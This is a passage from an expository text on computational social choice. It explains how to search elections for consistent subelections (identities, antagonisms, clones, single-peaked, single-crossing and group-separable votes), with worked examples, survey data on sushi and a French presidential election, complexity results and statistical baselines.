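The difference matters for algorithms. A transitive majority relation is enough to compute Kemeny's rule efficiently, but not to elect a Chamberlin–Courant committee, because cancelling opposite votes would leave some voters without a representative.

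## What can be found by searching for subelections with consistent votes?

In Dublin West, the best axis for all nine candidates fits only 2.9% of the complete ballots. Deleting candidates instead of voters may not preserve much more of an election. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* computes how many candidates must be deleted for all the voters to fit one structure, using elections over 15 candidates from sources such as tennis rankings, music charts and lap times in Formula 1 races. About 44% of these elections become single-peaked only after more than ten candidates are deleted, which leaves at most four. The figures for single-crossing and group-separable votes are almost the same. With no deletions, 1.3% of the elections are single-peaked, 2.3% are single-crossing and 1.6% are group-separable. Nearly all of these are boxing rankings that hardly differ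 from one another.

Some voters may still agree about some candidates. In *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) search for a large set of voters whose votes are consistent on a large set of candidates. They imagine a visitor from another planet who sees only people's rankings of foods. The visitor has no concept of meat or vegetarians, but could notice that many people rank tofu above eggs, eggs above fish and fish above meat.

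### Identity, antagonism and hidden clones

Janeczko and colleagues study three kinds of consistency:

- In an *identity*, all the selected voters rank the selected candidates in the same order.
- In an *antagonism*, half of the selected voters rank the selected candidates in one order and the other half in the reverse order.
- *Hidden clones* are candidates whom all the selected voters rank next to one another, in any order, in their full votes.

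They illustrate these with an invented election:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | a | d | a | f |
| b | b | f | e | c | e |
| c | a | e | f | b | a |
| f | d | b | c | d | b |
| e | e | c | b | e | c |
| d | f | d | a | f | d |

Voters 1, 3 and 6 all rank a, b, c and d in that order, so these three voters and four candidates form an identity. The candidates d, e and f form an antagonism for the whole electorate, because voters 2, 4 and 5 rank them in the order d, e, f and the others rank them in the order f, e, d. Every voter ranks e next to f and b next to c, and everyone except voter 3 ranks a, b and c in three consecutive places.

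The more candidates a shared order covers, the fewer voters usually agree on it. In this election, five voters agree on the order of some two candidates, four on some three, three on some four and two on some five. Janeczko and colleagues call the list of the largest possible numbers of agreeing voters, one for each number of candidates, the *identity signature* of the election. Their printed list omits the entries for two and five candidates, but everyone except voter 4 ranks a above d, and voters 2 and 5 agree on the order c b d e f.

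### How to search

For a given group of voters, we can find the largest identity with a graph. Its points are the candidates, and an arrow leads from x to y if all these voters prefer x to y. For voters 1, 3 and 6, the arrows lead from a to b, c and d, from b to c and d, from c to d, from f to e and d, and from e to d. Preferences are transitive, so the voters agree on every pair of candidates along a path, not only on neighbours. The longest path therefore gives the largest identity, which is a b c d here. The graph has no cycles, so an algorithm can find the longest path quickly.

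If we know which candidates to look at, the task is even easier. We remove the other candidates from every vote and find the order that occurs most often.

Finding an antagonism takes one more step. Suppose we have voters 2, 3, 5 and 6 and guess that c and f are the two ends of the order. Voters 2 and 5 prefer c to f and the other two prefer f to c, so the camps are equal in size, as the definition requires. Only b and e lie between c and f in all four votes, so we drop a and d. We then reverse the votes of voters 3 and 6 and look for an identity. All four votes are now c b e f, so these four voters form an antagonism over b, c, e and f. The full algorithm tries every pair of ends.

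The problem becomes NP-complete, for both identities and antagonisms, when we know neither the voters nor the candidates. The proof for identities starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether we can set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "x or y or not z" holds if at least one of its three parts does. The proof turns each variable into two candidates, "true" and "false". Many pairs of voters rank the two in opposite orders, so an identity of the required size can keep only one of them, which gives the variable its value. Each clause adds three voters, one for each part. Each of these voters ranks the candidate that contradicts her part too low to agree with the other voters, so she can join the identity only if we have dropped that candidate. An identity of the required size must include one voter per clause, which is possible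 exactly when the chosen values satisfy every clause.

Trying every set of candidates, or every set of voters, is still practical when there are at most about 20 or 30 of them. With ten candidates there are only 1,023 sets to try, however many people voted. For larger elections, Janeczko and colleagues use integer programming. If no subelection of the requested size has fully consistent votes, this method can also find the one that needs the fewest swaps to make its votes consistent.

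Hidden clones are easy to find even when we don't know which voters or candidates are involved. To find three clones, we list every set of three consecutive candidates in each vote and count how often each set occurs. Voter 1 contributes {a, b, c}, {b, c, f}, {c, e, f} and {d, e, f}. Across the six votes, {a, b, c} occurs five times and {d, e, f} four times. With m candidates, each vote contributes fewer than m sets of a given size, so the count takes seconds even with a few hundred voters and a few hundred candidates.

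Unlike identities, clones do not become easier to find as the sets get smaller. In the example, some set of four candidates are clones for three voters, and no set of four does better, but some set of five are clones for four voters, and all six are trivially clones for everyone. Whether candidates are clones also depends on candidates outside the set. Voter 3 ranks f and e between a and b, so a, b and c are not clones for her, but they would be if f and e withdrew.

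### Sushi and a presidential election

Janeczko and colleagues applied these searches to a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and to a 2017 field experiment in Grenoble in which people ranked the French presidential candidates. For comparison, they averaged the results of ten elections with completely random votes. The last column below instead gives the share of random votes that would fit one particular set of candidates chosen in advance, assuming that all 11 candidates of the first round were on the Grenoble ballots:

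| Finding | Share of voters | One fixed choice, random votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi: fatty tuna above cucumber roll | 88.3% | 50% |
| Sushi: fatty tuna, tuna, tuna roll, cucumber roll, in this order | 43.4% | 4% |
| Sushi: egg next to cucumber roll | 38.5% | 20% |
| Sushi: sea urchin, cucumber roll, egg, in this order or the reverse | 41.2% | 33% |
| Grenoble: Hamon above Le Pen | 89.2% | 50% |
| Grenoble: Arthaud next to Poutou | 46.7% | 18% |
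| Grenoble: Mélenchon, Hamon and Macron in consecutive places | 26.6% | 5% |

The order of the four kinds of sushi runs from the most expensive to the cheapest. Egg and cucumber roll are the only two vegetarian kinds in the survey. Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou both belong to the far left. The last group, which runs from the left to the centre-right, surprised the researchers at first. They point out that its three members were all major candidates and neighbours on the left-right axis, and that these voters clearly separated them from the right.

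Some of these findings are less informative than they seem. An identity over two candidates is only the largest pairwise majority in the election, which we could read off the majority relation. An antagonism over two candidates is only the pair that splits the voters most evenly. Squid and tuna roll "antagonise" 99.9% of the voters only in the sense that about as many people prefer squid as prefer tuna roll. Egg and cucumber roll may be neighbours in many votes because many people like both of them least, not because these people find them similar.

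The strongest result is the order of four kinds of sushi, which more than two in five voters share, but it does not show that these voters form a distinct group. The search selects voters because they agree, so their agreement is not evidence that they have anything else in common. If most people like fatty tuna best and cucumber roll least, with some individual variation, many of them will agree on a long order by chance. In 60 simulated elections whose voters were noisy copies of one ranking, with varying amounts of noise, an average of 20 out of 50 voters agreed on the order of some five of the ten candidates, compared with about five voters when votes were completely random. To show that the sushi voters are a real segment of the population, an analyst would need other information about them, such as their age or where they live.

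Janeczko and colleagues found that, for antagonism, the results in both datasets were almost the same as for random votes. So neither electorate contains two large, equal camps with opposite views on more than a few options.

### What later papers have added

The follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern clones. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (2025) distinguishes clones that only some voters rank side by side from *approximate clones*, which every voter ranks close together but not necessarily side by side. The first kind is easy to find, as before. Finding approximate clones is NP-hard, though it can be done quickly if no voter ranks the members far apart. Dividing all the candidates into a given number of imperfect clone sets of limited size is also NP-hard.

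*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines local elections in Scotland, where parties often run several candidates. None of these elections had perfect clones, meaning two candidates whom every voter ranked next to each other. Candidates from the same party came close, though, so requiring perfect clones would have missed a clear pattern. The PRAGMA research project in Kraków also lists a 2026 extended abstract on detecting approximate clones in approval ballots, another extension that Janeczko and colleagues had suggested.

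None of these papers addresses the question that Janeczko and colleagues left open about single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable votes. Faliszewski and colleagues count the swaps needed to give an election one of these structures without removing any voters or candidates.

### Why the three structures are natural targets

Identities and antagonisms are special cases of all three structures. If every voter ranks the candidates in one order or its reverse, the votes are single-peaked along that order. They are also single-crossing, and they are group-separable with a tree that splits off one candidate at a time. The largest subelection with any one of these structures is therefore at least as large as the largest identity or antagonism.

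The same simulations show how much a search for identities can miss. Each election had ten candidates and 50 voters, and the table gives the average number of voters in the largest find:

| How the votes arise | Two clones | Identity over five candidates | Antagonism over five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Single-peaked, each allowed vote equally likely | 35 | 40 | 12 |
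| Single-peaked, each candidate equally likely to be the favourite | 42 | 32 | 33 |
| Single-crossing | 34 | 30 | 18 |
| Group-separable, balanced tree | 50 | 9 | 12 |
| Group-separable, caterpillar tree | 50 | 9 | 12 |

In the single-peaked elections, the large identities result from the axis. Any voter whose favourite is among the six leftmost candidates ranks the sixth to the tenth candidates in that order. When all single-peaked votes are equally likely, this applies to about three quarters of the voters. An analyst who searched only for identities would report that 40 voters agree on five candidates, and would miss that all 50 votes are single-peaked on one axis of all ten candidates.

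In the group-separable elections, one tree fits all the votes, but the largest identity has only nine voters, close to the five found in random votes. The search for clones finds part of the tree, because the two candidates at its lowest split are always ranked next to each other, but it does not show how the other groups fit together.

The three structures are also practical to search for. They are hereditary, meaning that if an election has one of them, so does every subelection, so we only need to report the largest sizes, as in the identity signature. Clones lack this property. We can also check a proposed subelection quickly, without looking at the rest of the election. A successful check gives an axis, an order of voters or a tree, which an analyst can try to interpret. The selected voters can disagree about which candidate is best and still have a majority relation without cycles.

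For example, the 43.4% of voters who rank four kinds of sushi in the same order rank them from most to least expensive. Someone who ranks plain tuna first, fatty tuna second, then tuna roll and then cucumber roll is not in this group, but her ranking is single-peaked on the same price axis. Eight of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked on that axis. A search for single-peaked subelections could therefore find a larger group that judges sushi by price without agreeing on the ideal price.

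### The three structures in the six-voter election

Keeping all six candidates, we can find the largest set of voters for each structure in the invented election.

Voters 1, 3 and 6 are single-peaked on the axis d, e, f, a, b, c, but no four voters are single-peaked on any axis. In order of voter number, the candidates ranked last are d, f, d, a, f and d. At most two different candidates can come last in a single-peaked group, so a group of four must either be voters 1, 3, 4 and 6 or leave out voter 4.

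- Voters 1 and 4 cast opposite votes, so the only axis for both is a, b, c, f, e, d. Voter 3's top two, a and f, are not neighbours on it.
- If voter 4 is absent, the group contains voters who rank d last and voters who rank f last, so d and f are the two ends. Suppose voter 1 belongs to the group along with voter 2 or 5. Candidate e lies either between a and d or between a and f. Voters 2 and 5 rank both a and d above e, and voter 1 ranks both a and f above e, so there is a valley either way.
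- That leaves voters 2, 3, 5 and 6. Voter 3 needs a next to f, and voter 6 needs e next to f, but f is at an end and has only one neighbour.

Voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 have group-separable preferences. Each of them ranks one of the groups {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} entirely above the other. Within the first group, each ranks a either above or below both b and c, and within the second, each ranks f either above or below both d and e. No set of five voters has group-separable preferences. No split of the six candidates works for both voter 2 and voter 3, so a set of five must omit one of them and include voters 1, 5 and 6. The only split that works for both voter 1 and voter 6 separates d from the rest, and it fails for voter 5, who ranks d fourth.

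Five voters are single-crossing in the order 6, 3, 1, 5, 2. The swap distances between neighbours in this order are 2, 4, 4 and 2. They add up to 12, the distance between voters 6 and 2, so no pair of candidates changes places twice. Voter 4 cannot be added. Her vote is the reverse of voter 1's, so the two would have to be at the ends of the order, with the others sorted by distance from voter 1. This is impossible because voters 3 and 5 are both four swaps from voter 1 but have different votes.

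If we may delete candidates as well, more voters fit. The table gives the most voters for each number of candidates:

| Candidates kept | Identity | Antagonism | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Deleting one or two candidates can bring in voters who at first don't seem to fit with the rest. Deleting e lets voter 2 join voters 1, 3 and 6 on the axis f, a, b, c, d. Deleting d instead lets voter 6 join the four group-separable voters, because she then ranks e and f above a, b and c. Deleting both e and f makes all six votes single-crossing. Deleting a and d makes all six group-separable, since every voter then ranks b and c together and e and f together.

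### How hard the joint search is

The joint search is the problem of deciding whether an election contains a subelection that has a given structure and meets set minimums for the number of candidates and the number of voters. If all the candidates must be kept, this becomes the problem of deleting the fewest voters, which is NP-hard for single-peaked and group-separable votes. If all the voters must be kept, it becomes the problem of deleting the fewest candidates, which is NP-hard for single-crossing and group-separable votes. Both problems are special cases of the joint search, so the joint search is NP-hard for all three structures.

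For single-peaked and single-crossing votes, one half of the problem remains easy, and this helps when the election is small in the right direction:

- With few voters, we can try every set of voters and use the fast method for deleting candidates to find the largest single-peaked subelection for each.
- With few candidates, we can try every set of candidates and use the longest-path method for deleting voters to find the largest single-crossing subelection for each.

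With few candidates, we can also search for the other two structures directly by going through every set of candidates and every axis or tree for that set, and counting the votes that fit. Ten kinds of sushi give about 4.9 million combinations of a set and an axis, which a computer can check. The known hardness proof does not settle the case of single-crossing votes with few voters, because the vertex-cover construction that Elkind and colleagues describe can need up to 2m + 1 voters for m candidates.

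When nearly the whole election fits, we can also use the branching search for forbidden patterns. It works with deletions instead of swaps, as Bredereck and colleagues point out, and it still works if we may delete both voters and candidates. The bounds for a budget of d are the same as for swaps. The search has at most 6ᵈ branches for single-peaked and group-separable votes, where a pattern involves at most six voters and candidates in total, and 9ᵈ for single-crossing votes, where it involves at most nine. This is of little use for data like the Dublin ballots, where we would have to delete thousands of voters.

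### Why a search needs a baseline

A large electorate always contains some consistent subelections. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* notes that we never have to delete more than m − 2 of the m candidates to make an election single-peaked, because two candidates fit any axis. Any two voters are single-crossing on all the candidates. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and George Szekeres, any two voters who rank ten candidates put some four of them in the same order (an identity) or in opposite orders (an antagonism). Janeczko and colleagues therefore look only for subelections with reasonably many voters and candidates. They remark that we learn nothing interesting from two voters out of ten who agree on three candidates out of ten.

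We can calculate how many voters a search is bound to find, whatever the votes are. The averaging argument that gave a minimum share for the best axis in the Deliberative Polls also works for trees, for single orders and for the longest single-crossing lists:

| Candidates kept | Identity | Single-peaked or group-separable | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 67% | 67% |
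| 4 | 4.2% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 13% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

These minimums hold for every choice of candidates, and a search raises the result further by picking the best choice. In the simulations with ten candidates, two given candidates are next to each other in a fifth of random votes on average, or ten out of 50, but the best of the 45 pairs reached 17. The three structures allow many more votes than an identity does, so they must cover a larger share of voters to stand out from chance. For example, if 40% of voters rank four candidates in the same order, that is far above chance, but 40% fitting one axis on four candidates is close to the minimum for any election.

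The same reasoning applies to the six-voter election if we treat it as real data. Three random votes over six candidates are single-peaked at most 3.2% of the time. Six voters contain 20 groups of three, so random votes would give up to 0.6 single-peaked groups on average, and finding one means little. Four random votes are group-separable at most 0.4% of the time. Six voters contain 15 groups of four, so the chance of finding a group-separable one among random votes is below 6%. Finding one would therefore be better evidence than finding a single-peaked group, but still weak.

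Completely random votes are also a lenient baseline. Real voters usually agree to some extent on which candidates are good, and this alone produces large identities, as happened with the noisy copies of one ranking. An analyst could compare the subelection she found with those in random elections that have the same pairwise majorities as the real one. She could also choose the candidates and the axis using half of the voters, then count how many of the other half fit. The second half played no part in the choice, so the search cannot have inflated the share that fits.
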